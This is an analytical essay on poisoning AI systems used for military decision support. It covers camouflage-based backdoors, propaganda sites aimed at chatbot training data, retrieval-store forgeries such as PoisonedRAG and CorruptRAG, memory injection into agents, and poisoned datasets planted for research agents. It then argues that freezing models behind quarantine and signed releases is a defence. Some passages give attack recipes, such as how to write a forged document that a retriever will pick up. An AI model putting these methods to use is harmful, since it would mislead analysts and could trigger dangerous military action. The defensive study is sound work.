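If an army parks inflatable launchers in a field and an analyst takes them for real ones, the analyst has been fooled for a day, which is ordinary deception. But if the analyst labels the images "launcher" and a developer later trains a new model on those false labels, the model will learn to look for features of the inflatable, even though everyone who handled the labels acted honestly.

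A more careful adversary could poison the data without relying on false labels. It could cover its fuel lorries with a distinctive striped tarpaulin and leave them in the open for months, where analysts would correctly label them "fuel lorry". A model trained on these images may learn to associate the stripes with fuel lorries. On the day of an attack, the adversary could put the same tarpaulin over its launchers, which the model might then mistake for fuel lorries. The National Academies call backdoors that leave the labels unchanged "particularly insidious". Twenty lorries photographed on 50 satellite passes would yield 1,000 images, about the number of examples it took to plant a hidden action in the fine-tuning experiments, though those experiments were on language models.

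This would be harder than it sounds, because the adversary doesn't know which images the other side keeps for training and can't test the resulting model. A thousand pictures of the same lorries in the same yard might teach a model to recognise the yard instead of the tarpaulin. The stripes would also have to stay rare on vehicles that the adversary doesn't control. But a military can't prevent this by guarding its networks, because it needs pictures of the enemy's equipment and the enemy decides how that equipment looks. The National Academies recommended that the Air Force study this scenario, in which an adversary influences training through camouflage and concealment without breaching any system.

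### The Pravda network

The best-known attempt to influence commercial language models through the public web is the Pravda network. In February 2024 the French government agency VIGINUM exposed more than 190 coordinated websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda across Europe, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a language model whose developers filtered the network out of its training data. The sites published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. They copy Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and carry no original reporting, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

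Few people seem to read these sites. The Decoder put the audience of one at under 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, a US research group, concluded that the intended readers were probably machines and called the tactic "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model). It inferred this from how the sites look and how much they publish. The group wrote only of a "potential intent" in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

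In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that it had tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network and that about a third of the answers repeated them. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* cites this finding and states that the network's articles enter the training data of major chatbots.

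NewsGuard's test can't establish that the chatbots learned the false claims in training. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a false claim may come from a page the chatbot just found. NewsGuard wrote that the network was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). In a military system, an administrator could block such pages by switching off web search, but a claim learned in training would remain in the model's weights.

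Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much smaller effect. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok the same 13 questions four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which gave 416 answers. Five per cent of the answers supported a false claim. Eight per cent cited a Pravda site, but most of those disputed the claim or called it unverified. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

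The choice of questions accounts for part of the gap. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions, for not publishing all of them, and for counting answers that mentioned a false claim only to flag it as disinformation. In their own test, nearly all the citations of Pravda came in response to narrow questions that closely matched its stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. They conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda because little else existed on those subjects, a situation they call a data void.

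That conclusion is less comforting for an intelligence analyst than for an ordinary user. Riddle notes in its comparison of the two studies that propaganda works especially well where reliable information is scarce. An analyst may well ask about a minor airfield or an obscure militia that no newspaper has covered. An adversary could influence the answer by publishing the only ten pages on the subject, without needing 3.6 million articles.

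Later tests also found few citations of the network. Journalists at the German broadcaster NDR saw it cited in response to 2 of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. The largest study, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), was written for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga and covers 18,263 answers from four AI assistants, collected around Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. When users asked in Russian, 34.6 per cent of answers cited sources that a hostile state owned or influenced, compared with 9.8 per cent in English and 4.0 per cent in Latvian. But the Pravda network supplied only 1 per cent of those citations, and most of the rest were to openly Russian state media and institutions.

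Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the language gap mainly to how the assistants choose sources, because the gap did not widen before the vote. They also found that hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects, which data voids can't explain. But the two studies counted different things, and a data void may still explain why a chatbot cites Pravda in particular.

The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that chatbots give 500,000 or more Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine a month across the European Union. The estimate multiplies survey data on chatbot use by the popularity of Ukraine as a search topic, then by further estimates of answers per visit and of Russian influence, so an error in any of these carries through to the total. Even if the total is right, it doesn't show how many of those answers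 came from a model's weights.

### State media in the weights

There is better evidence of influence through training data, but it concerns Chinese state media. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines six studies, ranging from searches of open training data to experiments and audits of commercial models.

Researchers first compared articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected with the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset. Over 3.1 million documents in the dataset, or 1.64 per cent, shared long passages with those articles, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 per cent. Commercial models could complete between 3 and almost 10 per cent of distinctive phrases from state media, so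 they had probably seen this material in training.

To test the effect, the researchers further trained Llama 2 13B, an open model with little Chinese in its original data, on scripted articles. After training on 6,400 articles, the model answered questions in Chinese about the Chinese government more favourably than the original model almost 80 per cent of the time. Training on other Chinese texts also made its answers more favourable, but by less. Waight and colleagues believe the influence on commercial models has so far been an unintended result of China's control of its domestic media. Their audits date from 2023 and 2024, but Messing, one of the team, has since found that newer models complete the state media phrases at substantially higher rates.

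These results show that a state can shift a model's weights by publishing a great deal of text. The shift changed the general tone of answers about a government. This could skew a staff officer's briefing on a foreign leader, but it is a much less specific effect than making a model overlook a particular launcher.

The study also shows that such material is hard to block by source. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news website; the rest were copies on other sites. The developers of *TildeOpen LLM* excluded websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and also filtered Russian text by topic. They believe they were the first to filter Russian state propaganda from training data. If Russian propaganda spreads as Chinese state media do, a list of banned websites alone would miss most of the copies.

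### Is there a confirmed military case?

None of the cases above is a confirmed poisoning of a military system. To confirm one, investigators would have to find the corrupted examples, show that someone planted them on purpose, and link them to errors in a model that an armed force was using.

The cases that specialists cite are civilian. Hershkovitz, writing for a national security readership in April 2026, presents four prominent real-world examples: the Pravda network, the Wikipedia and LAION weaknesses, Microsoft's chatbot Tay and a study of warfarin dosing. Users changed Tay's behaviour in 2016 by talking to it. The warfarin case was a 2018 research study in which small changes to medical data misdirected a model that recommends doses of the blood thinner. The Wikipedia and LAION work was also research, and the researchers changed nothing that the public could download.

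Claims that adversaries are already trying to poison military AI give little detail. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, writes that adversaries are "actively seeking ways" to compromise defence AI and may be targeting its data. The article names no incident and promotes an industry conference. It also cites 2025 guidance from the US cyber security agency CISA and its partners, and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Both reasonably treat poisoning as a risk to prepare for, but neither is evidence that an attack has happened.

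Carlini and colleagues looked for real attacks on public data, but only for split-view poisoning. They searched two image datasets for websites that had changed both their owner and their pictures. In one dataset, the only clear match belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. In the other, they found nothing malicious. The search relied on records of what the original pictures looked like. Outsiders can't run even this limited check on a classified dataset.

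How much the lack of reports should reassure anyone depends on how likely a real case would be to become public:

P(case, given no report) = p × (1 − d) / (1 − p × d)

Here p is the probability, before looking at the record, that a case has occurred, and d is the probability that the public would know about it if it had. Suppose p is 20 per cent. If d is 90 per cent, the absence of reports lowers the probability of a case to about 2 per cent. If d is 10 per cent, the probability falls only to about 18 per cent. These inputs are invented, but there are good reasons to think that d is low.

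A military that discovered poisoning would want to hide the weakness from other adversaries, and the attacker would want to keep the poisoning secret so it could continue to use it. The military may also not know its data was poisoned, because a backdoor can lie dormant until a crisis, as Hershkovitz warns, and its effects can look like ordinary error.

Despite military secrecy, reporters learned of the Pentagon's inquiry into the Minab school strike, but that strike killed many people in a place that journalists could identify. A launcher missing from a target list gives them nothing comparable to investigate.

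None of this makes it likely that an attack has succeeded. The National Academies judge that the most likely risks to military AI come through ordinary cyber intrusion, and that attacks on the surrounding software and networks may be a larger danger than new attacks specific to AI. An adversary already inside a targeting network could delete a record, which would have a quicker and more certain effect than poisoning training data.

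### What isolation closes, and what commercial models reopen

A military can prevent much of this by training only on data that it collects, labels and stores itself. Buying an expired domain or flooding the web with articles then achieves nothing. An adversary could still use insiders, corrupt data from allies or alter the physical scene being recorded, but these methods take more effort or luck. The National Academies also recommend keeping training and test data off operational networks, so that an intruder in one can't easily reach the other.

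This is feasible for a model that only has to recognise vehicles in photographs, but not for a large language model, which needs far more text than any armed force is likely to own. Carlini and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 500 billion parameters would need about 11 trillion tokens. Armed forces therefore begin with a commercial model, whose training data an adversary can reach through the public web. Fine-tuning the model on classified reports may not remove a backdoor planted this way, since the backdoors in the agent experiments of Hu and colleagues remained after further training on clean data.

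Commercial models also make attacks easier to prepare. The National Academies consider it impractical for an adversary to get full access to a model inside a protected Air Force system, but they note that an attack developed on a more accessible model may also work on the protected one. If the military system is built on an openly published model, the adversary can download the same weights and test attacks on them, though it will not have the military's own fine-tuning data.

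## What can corrupted operational data do to a model that is no longer learning?

A frozen model keeps the same weights, w, but it still reads a new input, x, for every request. For an AI-DSS, x contains much more than the user's question:

x = question + live feeds + retrieved documents + saved notes

An adversary who falsifies any of the last three can change the answer without altering the model's weights, so engineers who inspected the model afterwards would find nothing wrong with it.

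Armed forces still have a reason to keep adding to x. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* notes that decision-support systems generally work better with more data, which encourages militaries to mix their own sensor data with commercial and open-source material. It also warns that AI can produce forged documents and synthetic images at scale.

How long a false input does harm depends largely on where the software stores it. New reports on a live feed replace old ones within minutes, but a document stays in the retrieval store until someone removes it. If an AI agent has written itself a note based on that document, the note can remain after the document is removed.

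### False positions

A ship's navigation receiver calculates its position by timing faint radio signals from satellites. An adversary can spoof the receiver by transmitting stronger counterfeit signals, timed to match a different place. The receiver then calculates a false position and may show no sign of a fault. Jamming, a cruder attack, only drowns out the real signals.

One spoofed receiver can mislead many observers because ships broadcast their positions over a radio system called AIS, and aircraft over one called ADS-B. Neither system authenticates its messages, so an adversary can also invent a track for a ship that is somewhere else or doesn't exist. In June 2021, false AIS tracks showed a British destroyer and a Dutch frigate approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol while webcams showed both ships in port at Odesa.

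Interference can also have physical consequences. In May 2025 the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea near Jeddah. Its broadcast position had been jumping implausibly, and maritime analysts suspected interference with satellite navigation. Neither case is known to have misled an AI-DSS, but people already build AI tools on this kind of data. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in September 2026 it had disrupted an Iran-linked actor who used Claude to help build software for tracking US naval forces from public information. The actor gathered material that included ship and aircraft transponder identifiers.

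Tracking software usually softens the effect of a single false report by blending it with what the software already expected:

new estimate = prediction + K × (reported position − prediction)

K is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a new report counts. Suppose spoofing has moved the software's estimate of an anchored ship's position 10 kilometres from the truth, and then stops. If K is 0.4, each true report removes 40 per cent of the remaining error. The error falls to 6 kilometres after one report and to about 0.8 kilometres after five. Large ships at anchor normally broadcast every three minutes, so most of the error would be gone within a quarter of an hour.

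Many trackers also discard reports that are too far from the predicted position. This prevents a sudden jump, but an adversary can get around it by moving the false position a little at a time. The same rule can then delay recovery, because the ship's true position is now 10 kilometres from the predicted one. The software may reject the true reports or display them as a second ship.

The effect ends when the spoofing stops and enough true reports have arrived. An operator can end it sooner by checking the position against radar or a photograph, neither of which relies on the ship's own broadcast. But a strike planned in the meantime may already have gone ahead, and the false track may stay in an archive that analysts consult later.

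### False documents in the retrieval store

When a user asks a question, software called a retriever converts it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares that list with one for each document in the store. It passes the few documents with the closest lists to the language model, which writes an answer from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) introduced the attack on this process. For the attack to work, the retriever must select the planted text, and the language model must give the adversary's answer after reading it. The simplest version uses a separate part of the text for each step. The text opens with the target question, which makes it a close match, and continues with a passage that supports the false answer. To convince a planner that a certain bridge could not carry tanks, an adversary would write "Can the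 bridge carry tanks?" followed by an invented engineering survey.

In one test, the researchers added five such texts for each target question to a store of 2,681,468 clean ones. The system gave the adversary's answer to 97 per cent of the target questions, even though the attack used no knowledge of the retriever's inner workings. The large number of clean texts offered little protection because the model read only the few texts that the retriever selected.

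*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that the attack works only if the planted texts outnumber those with the correct answer among the documents retrieved. If the retriever selects five documents and three of them describe the bridge correctly, two forgeries will probably fail. An adversary would therefore do better to target a bridge that appears in one old survey than one that engineers inspect every month.

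The same paper proposes an attack called CorruptRAG, which needs only one planted text per question. In one version, the text states that the correct answer, found in many older documents, is outdated and that the latest data confirm the false one. This may lead a model to disregard the correct documents, however many there are. The paper compares CorruptRAG with four earlier attacks on three public datasets. Neither paper reports tests on a military system, and both assume that the adversary can guess roughly what the user will ask and get a text into the store.

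A forgery may go undeleted for a long time, because the user sees only a plausible answer and will usually question it only if other evidence contradicts it. Automatic defences may not help much. *PoisonedRAG* tested rewording the questions and screening for text with unusual perplexity, and found both insufficient. Deleting only some of the forgeries may achieve nothing. If an administrator deletes one of five and a correct document takes its place, the remaining four still outnumber it. Freezing the contents of the store in advance would keep out later forgeries, but it would also keep out new information.

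### Poisoned data that an agent finds for itself

Those attacks require access to a particular store. Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, tested an attack that needs no such access. They left poisoned datasets where AI agents doing scientific research might find them, and gave the agents no hint that the datasets existed.

The researchers took real data on five subjects, including hiring discrimination, traffic policing and the safety of self-driving cars. For each subject they made two poisoned versions, one that contradicted what the real data showed and one that exaggerated it. They invented records, changed existing values and in one case created an extra dataset. They gave every poisoned dataset a misleading README, the file that tells users what a dataset contains. A different member of the team wrote the research requests, so that the poisoned data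 would not be tailored to them.

The team put the datasets in private repositories on four popular platforms, including GitHub and Kaggle, and altered the platforms' replies so that the repositories looked public to the agents. This kept the false data away from real scientists. The agents were Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, running models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each received three kinds of request, from a single neutral sentence to a long prompt that asked for critical analysis. The team ran every combination five times, for a total of 450 runs.

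The agents retrieved the poisoned dataset in 84.22 per cent of runs. In 49.56 per cent of runs, the agent reported the false findings without any caveat. In another 9.78 per cent, it reported them with a caveat or noticed an error in the data. Results did not differ significantly between poison that contradicted the real data and poison that exaggerated it, which suggests that an adversary could push the conclusion either way. Another language model scored the runs, but its scores agreed closely with those of a researcher who labelled 45 of them by hand.

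The agents flagged a problem in only 27 of the 450 runs (6 per cent). In 23 of those, they blamed a mistake in method or reporting, and in the other four an agent recognised deliberate manipulation.

When the attack failed, it was often because the agent had never downloaded the poisoned dataset. This happened in 71 of the 183 failed runs, as calculated from the published percentages. Some agents searched with a single broad word, which buried the dataset among too many results, while others used so many keywords that it didn't appear.

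The critical prompt reduced the share of runs with a poisoned conclusion from 61.33 to 26.67 per cent. Gyevnár and colleagues attribute much of the apparent resistance to agents not retrieving the data, but judging by their figures, this explains only part of the improvement. Retrieval fell from 90.67 to 76.67 per cent, which alone would have lowered the share of poisoned conclusions to about 52 per cent. Among runs that did retrieve the dataset, that share fell from about 68 to 35 per cent. Most of the improvement came from agents setting the data aside after retrieving it. They did not become reliably better at recognising poison, and often rejected the data because they judged it unsuitable for the kind of analysis the prompt requested.

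If agents avoid a dataset mainly because they don't find it or it doesn't suit their method, an adversary should succeed more often with a better-designed dataset that ranks higher in search results. Three of the four platforms count downloads by a dataset's owner, so an adversary could make its own dataset look popular.

Finding the genuine data as well did not always help. Some agents criticised the genuine dataset because of a claim in the poisoned dataset's README that the genuine one's methods were flawed. One agent described the poisoned dataset as pre-registered, meaning that its researchers had published their plan in advance, although the dataset contained no such claim.

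The team then tested two defences in another 450 runs, a third of which had no defence, for comparison. When agents were told to act as rigorous, sceptical scientists, the attack still fully succeeded in 16.67 per cent of runs. When they were instructed to audit each dataset's provenance, it never fully succeeded. The audit involved looking for papers that cited the dataset, checking its popularity, looking for odd statistics, comparing it with related datasets and considering whether someone had manipulated it. Agents still used the poisoned data in 40 per cent of the audited runs, but always with a caveat or some sign that they had noticed a problem.

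The two best predictors that the audit would rate poisoned data as high-risk were disagreement with other datasets and simple statistical oddities, such as impossible values. The audit might therefore help an intelligence analyst less on a subject with only one dataset. The agents also had free access to the internet, which a system on a classified network would not have. Poisoned data would first have to enter that network through a person or an approved feed.

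### Notes that outlast their source

Agents that work on long tasks often save notes so they don't have to start again each time. Suppose an agent monitoring roads near a border reads a planted report that white lorries on the northern road belong to an aid agency. It saves the note "White lorries, northern road: aid convoys, low priority." The next day an administrator discovers that the report was forged and deletes it, but the note remains. If the note doesn't name its source, nobody has an obvious reason to connect it with the forgery. The agent reads the note before each new task and may write further notes that rely on it.

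An adversary can sometimes do this without planting a document. In 2025 Dong, Xu and colleagues demonstrated an attack called MINJA, in which someone with ordinary user access plants false records in an agent's memory through queries alone. The agent saves the records itself, then retrieves them when another user asks about something related. MINJA requires several users to share one memory, so giving each user a separate memory would block it, but a false document could still produce a false note.

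The effect lasts until someone deletes the note and anything the agent derived from it. If the software records the source of every note, an administrator can search for those that came from the forged report and delete them. Otherwise the safe choice is to wipe the whole memory, including the useful notes. Reinstalling the model would not remove the notes, because they are stored outside it.

### How a false answer became an intelligence report

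A false claim can also spread beyond the software through official documents. Lillis and Cohen (2026) described such a case for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. During the war with Iran that spring, an intelligence report that circulated across the US military falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The accounts describe an error and do not suggest that an adversary caused it.

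Schuler, citing CNN, writes that an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which went out to the military.

The second step made the error harder to see. An officer who receives a chatbot's answer knows it came from a chatbot and may ask for evidence. But the finished report looked like any other, which gave the claim authority without anyone having to forge anything. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* notes that military decision-makers are used to treating that format as reliable.

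US forces began preparing to intercept the ship. Four people described the episode to CNN. Two said that armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said that military aircraft were already in the air, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) quotes one source as saying that the report "almost started a war". That is one anonymous person's judgement, but an armed boarding of a Chinese ship would have been dangerous even if it had not led to war.

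Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials looked more closely at the intelligence behind the report and found that the analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. The military called off the operation and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, so outsiders can't tell whether the chatbot invented the nuclear components or misread an ambiguous entry. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that a former senior official told CNN the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff", so the distinction may not matter much. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's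 cargo as nuclear materials* says nobody has disclosed which checks, if any, the report passed before it circulated.

Several officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools and safety standards, with no single standard for verifying the tools' output. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* also relays complaints that AI pressures analysts to work faster and that younger analysts are more likely to trust it without enough scrutiny. These conditions make a check more likely to fail if it depends on someone deciding to look again.

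The check worked because officials went back to the evidence. Rereading the finished report would probably not have exposed the error. But the same check could have failed if an adversary had forged the manifest, because the source document would have supported the false claim. Officials would then have needed independent evidence about the cargo, such as records from the port where the ship was loaded.

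Cancelling the operation would not by itself have removed the report from military databases. If a copy remained in a database that an AI-DSS searches, a later user could receive the same false claim, now with an official intelligence report as its source.

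## Why does freezing a model between training and deployment contain poisoning?

A forged report in a database can mislead anyone whose question causes the system to retrieve it. If the model also updates its weights using the reports it retrieves, the forgery can alter answers to unrelated questions, and deleting the report won't undo the changes. Freezing the model stops that spread because operational data can then reach the weights only when developers train a new version, and people can check the data first.

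### Two designs

Under continuous learning, a system takes a training step after each input or small batch of inputs. If w(t) stands for the weights at the moment input x(t) arrives, then

w(t+1) = w(t) − η∇L(w(t), x(t))

where ∇L is the slope of the loss and η is the size of the step. After T inputs, the steps add up:

w(T) = w(0) − η × (slope for x(0) + slope for x(1) + … + slope for x(T−1))

Every input the system has learned from has a term in that sum. A hostile input adds its own term and also alters the later terms, because the system computes each new slope from weights the hostile input has already changed.

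In a frozen model, the weights w(t) equal w(0) for every t, so the answer to any request is f(x(t), w(0)). A forged report that arrives after deployment can therefore affect only the answers that draw on it, directly or through saved notes.

The vehicle classifier described earlier has a threshold of 6, midway between the average scores of military vehicles (8) and civilian ones (4). Suppose it keeps learning after deployment, and each new civilian record moves the civilian average 1 per cent of the way towards that record's score. Five false civilian records with a score of 14 raise the average to about 4.49 and the threshold to about 6.25, so a launcher that scores 6.2 passes as civilian. About 20 ordinary civilian records then bring the threshold back below 6.2.

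An adversary who understood this would send the five records just before moving the launcher. Those records would not change a frozen classifier's threshold, which stays at 6 until developers release a new version. A real network that keeps learning may not recover as the unfrozen classifier does, because a backdoor can persist if later clean data never contradicts it.

Continuous learning also requires labels, but live reports seldom arrive with correct ones, so the system has to take them from users' corrections, later events or its own earlier answers. Using its own answers is especially risky, because a system that has mistaken a launcher for a lorry would then train on that mistake, even if the adversary sent nothing more.

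### Tay and the Army's question

The usual example of a system corrupted in use is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Microsoft withdrew it within a day, after users had induced it to post racist and abusive messages, and blamed a coordinated attack by some of those users. Tay doesn't clearly show that users can corrupt a deployed model's weights, because Microsoft never published a full account of how it worked, and in some of the worst posts it was repeating users' words at their request, which requires no learning. It does show how quickly hostile users can exploit a system that takes their input without checking it.

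At a conference in 2024, Jennifer Swanson, then the US Army's deputy assistant secretary for data, engineering and software, asked how you manage a system on the battlefield if it continues to learn, how you make sure it doesn't "completely go wild", and how you would know that nobody had poisoned its data. According to Breaking Defense's *‘Poisoned’ data could wreck AIs in wartime, warns Army software acquisition chief*, she did not think the Army's data were poisoned at the time, but she expected a capable enemy to try to poison them.

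Swanson worried more about the "regular" AI that would inform soldiers' decisions in battle than about chatbots. She thought language models could be protected fairly simply, by training them on verified military data inside a firewalled network. For the regular AI, the Army wanted a secure way to update models quickly during operations. She said the Army had asked about a hundred companies how to do this and hardly any had an answer.

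### Deployed models do not learn by default

A deployed model learns from new data only if engineers build it to. They must supply a source of labels, run the training algorithm alongside the model and let it overwrite the weights. If any of these is missing, the weights stay the same no matter how many reports the model processes. Swanson assumes that the system learns in use, and Breaking Defense explains the danger by stating that machine learning algorithms "keep learning as they're exposed to new data". This is true of only some systems. Spam filters and video recommenders, for example, often update themselves from users' behaviour.

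Continuous training also costs more. In *As the U.S. Military Integrates Artificial Intelligence, Data Integrity is Top Priority*, Blake, chief architect at the security company Owl Cyber Defense, notes that continuous training on a classified network requires training and inference hardware running in parallel, whereas inference alone needs a simpler setup.

A frozen model can look as if it is learning even without saved notes or earlier messages. A chatbot may answer the same question differently on Monday and Tuesday because the software picks at random among likely next words, or because the supplier has replaced the model with a newer one under the same product name.

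The word "drift" adds to the confusion. Blake writes that a model doesn't maintain a steady state after training, but he then describes a changing world. The model's accuracy falls because new data no longer resemble the old, even if its weights never change. In a March 2026 memorandum, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, warned that Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced". That is a reasonable worry about a retrained model, but new data can't degrade the weights of a frozen one.

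### Ninety days in quarantine

Suppose an AI-DSS takes in 10,000 reports a day and an adversary wrote 20 of them. With continuous learning, those 20 reports change the model's weights on the day they arrive. Someone checking every report first would have under nine seconds for each, working day and night. By day 50 the model would have learned from 1,000 hostile reports, roughly the number of examples with which Pallakonda and colleagues commonly managed to plant a hidden action during fine-tuning. The comparison is only a rough guide because their experiments used purpose-made poison and a different kind of task.

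Now suppose the same system uses a frozen model and developers release a new version every 90 days. Between releases, copies of the reports stay in quarantine.

reports in quarantine = 90 × 10,000 = 900,000

hostile reports = 90 × 20 = 1,800

hostile share = 1,800 / 900,000 = 0.2 per cent

Freezing a model helps because it gives developers time to inspect new data before training on it. Waiting alone doesn't dilute the poison, because clean and hostile reports keep accumulating in the same proportion as on the first day. If developers trained the new version on the whole batch without inspecting it, the model would learn from the same hostile reports as a continuously learning system, only later.

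Delay helps partly because later evidence can expose false reports. A forged report on day 3 might claim that floods have destroyed a bridge. Nobody can check the claim that day, but by day 40 satellites may have photographed lorries crossing the bridge. Reviewers can also examine the whole batch. They might overlook twenty reports a day from an obscure source but notice an odd phrase repeated across 1,800 of them.

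The delay hampers the adversary too. If a system learns from new data immediately, an adversary who can see any of its effects, such as which decoys draw attention, can send some poisoned data, watch what changes and adjust. With a 90-day cycle, each such experiment takes months, and a failed one may leave evidence in the quarantined data.

This protection is uneven, however, because reports wait 45 days on average but one that arrives on the last day waits only a few hours. An adversary who knew the release date could send poisoned reports just before then, much as a vandal could edit a Wikipedia article just before a snapshot. A minimum holding period would close this gap. If the release on day 90 used only reports that arrived by day 60, every report would have waited at least 30 days.

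The US National Security Agency, with other US agencies and partners in Australia, Britain and New Zealand, gives similar advice about snapshots of crowd-sourced websites (NSA, 2025). The agencies recommend measures that increase how long an attacker must keep control of the data. They add that these measures depend on reviewers who can recognise a malicious edit.

Engineers could contain poisoning to some extent under continuous learning by saving a copy of the weights every hour, testing each copy and going back to an earlier one if something looks wrong. This amounts to a release cycle of one hour, so continuous learning and freezing lie on a scale. Containment depends on how long data wait and whether anybody checks them before they affect the deployed model.

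### Tests and faults become easier to interpret

Freezing also keeps test results valid for the version tested. If evaluators spend two weeks testing a model that learns in use, its weights will have changed by the time they report. The NSA advises organisations to verify and validate a system each time new data or user feedback enters the model. Under a 90-day cycle, that means about four rounds of testing a year. A system that learned from each of 10,000 reports a day would need constant testing, which nobody could do thoroughly.

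Freezing a model also makes it easier to find the cause of a fault. The NSA suggests that gradual changes in a model's performance probably indicate drift, whereas abrupt ones probably indicate an attack. This is a weak guide for a system that learns in use, because a patient adversary can feed it poisoned data slowly enough to look like drift. With a frozen model, investigators know that the weights haven't changed since release. If its answers get worse, they can look first at the inputs, the retrieval store and the surrounding software. They can also rerun the model on last month's inputs to see whether it gives the same answers, allowing for any randomness in how it chooses words.

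### How a separated system works

Freezing a model does little if an intruder, or the system's own software, can overwrite its weights. A full design therefore separates the network where the model runs from the network where developers train it. A forged report might claim, for example, that a bridge on the northern road can carry only 20 tonnes, too little for a tank.

1. The report arrives on the operational network. The frozen model reads it and may give a planner a wrong answer. The software that runs the model has permission to read the weights but not to change them.
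2. A copy of the report passes to the training side through a controlled one-way link, which can't carry anything back.
3. The copy waits in quarantine, with a record of its source and time of arrival, until reviewers have checked it.
4. Developers train a candidate model on a separate network, using only data that reviewers have released from quarantine.
5. In the release review, evaluators who did not train the candidate compare it with the version in use.
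6. If the candidate passes, the evaluators sign its weights. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify, and it stops matching if a single weight changes. The operational network loads only weights with a valid signature.
7. The previous version stays in storage, so that operators can return to it.

The forged report can mislead the planner in step 1, but it has to get past the reviewers and then the evaluators before it can change a deployed model.

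Militaries already use equipment that could handle the transfer in step 2. Blake describes cross domain solutions, which sit between classified and unclassified networks, log everything that crosses, and let through only data that have the expected format and values within accepted ranges. Blake recommends a coarse screen to remove redundant or low-quality data, followed by a finer one for format and logic. These checks would catch a bridge capacity of minus 20 tonnes but would miss the forged report, because 20 tonnes is an ordinary capacity for a bridge.

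For quarantine and training, the NSA recommends a signed database that lets people add entries but not silently alter old ones. If someone crops a photograph, the cropped version becomes a new entry with a note of the change. Before each training run, the developers' software verifies the database's certificate. If the check fails, the developers should abort the run and audit the whole database. An intruder who got into the quarantine store could still add false data, but any change to reports that reviewers had already approved would leave a trace.

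The new weights must also travel back to the operational network, so the one-way link needs a counterpart in the other direction. The signature protects this return path by proving that the weights are the ones the evaluators approved. The evaluators could still have approved a model that was already poisoned, in which case freezing preserves the poison.

Rolling back a model can be fast. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, swapping one AI model for another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes far longer. The Pentagon gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems. Returning to a previous version of the same model should require less retraining than changing supplier.

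Operators also need to know how far back to go. If a hostile source first contributed to version 7 and analysts expose it after the release of version 9, restoring version 8 would restore the poison. The last safe version is 6, and developers can establish this only if they recorded which data went into each release. Even then, rollback restores only the weights and leaves existing reports and stored documents as they were.

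### Biba's rule

Computer scientists worked out the principle behind this design half a century ago. Security specialists distinguish between confidentiality, keeping information secret, and integrity, keeping it free of unauthorised changes. Banerjee and Aarne apply the idea of integrity to a model's weights, its training data and the machines that train and run it. They argue that governments and companies have neglected integrity in favour of confidentiality.

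David Bell and Leonard LaPadula devised the best-known rules for confidentiality in the 1970s. These forbid a person or program to read material above their clearance or to write secrets into a less secret file. Kenneth Biba, of the American research organisation MITRE, reversed these rules to protect integrity. His strict policy forbids a process to read data less trusted than itself or to write to anything more trusted than itself.

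Continuous learning breaks Biba's rule because it uses data from the live feeds to update the weights. The weights are among the most trusted parts of an AI-DSS, since every answer depends on them, while the feeds are among the least trusted, since an enemy can write to them.

A frozen design separates training from inference. Training is a trusted process that reads only approved data and writes the weights. Inference is less trusted. It may read the weights and the feeds, but it may write only answers, which are no more trustworthy than the least reliable thing it read. The false report about the Chinese ship's cargo broke this rule because a chatbot's answer was treated as a trusted document.

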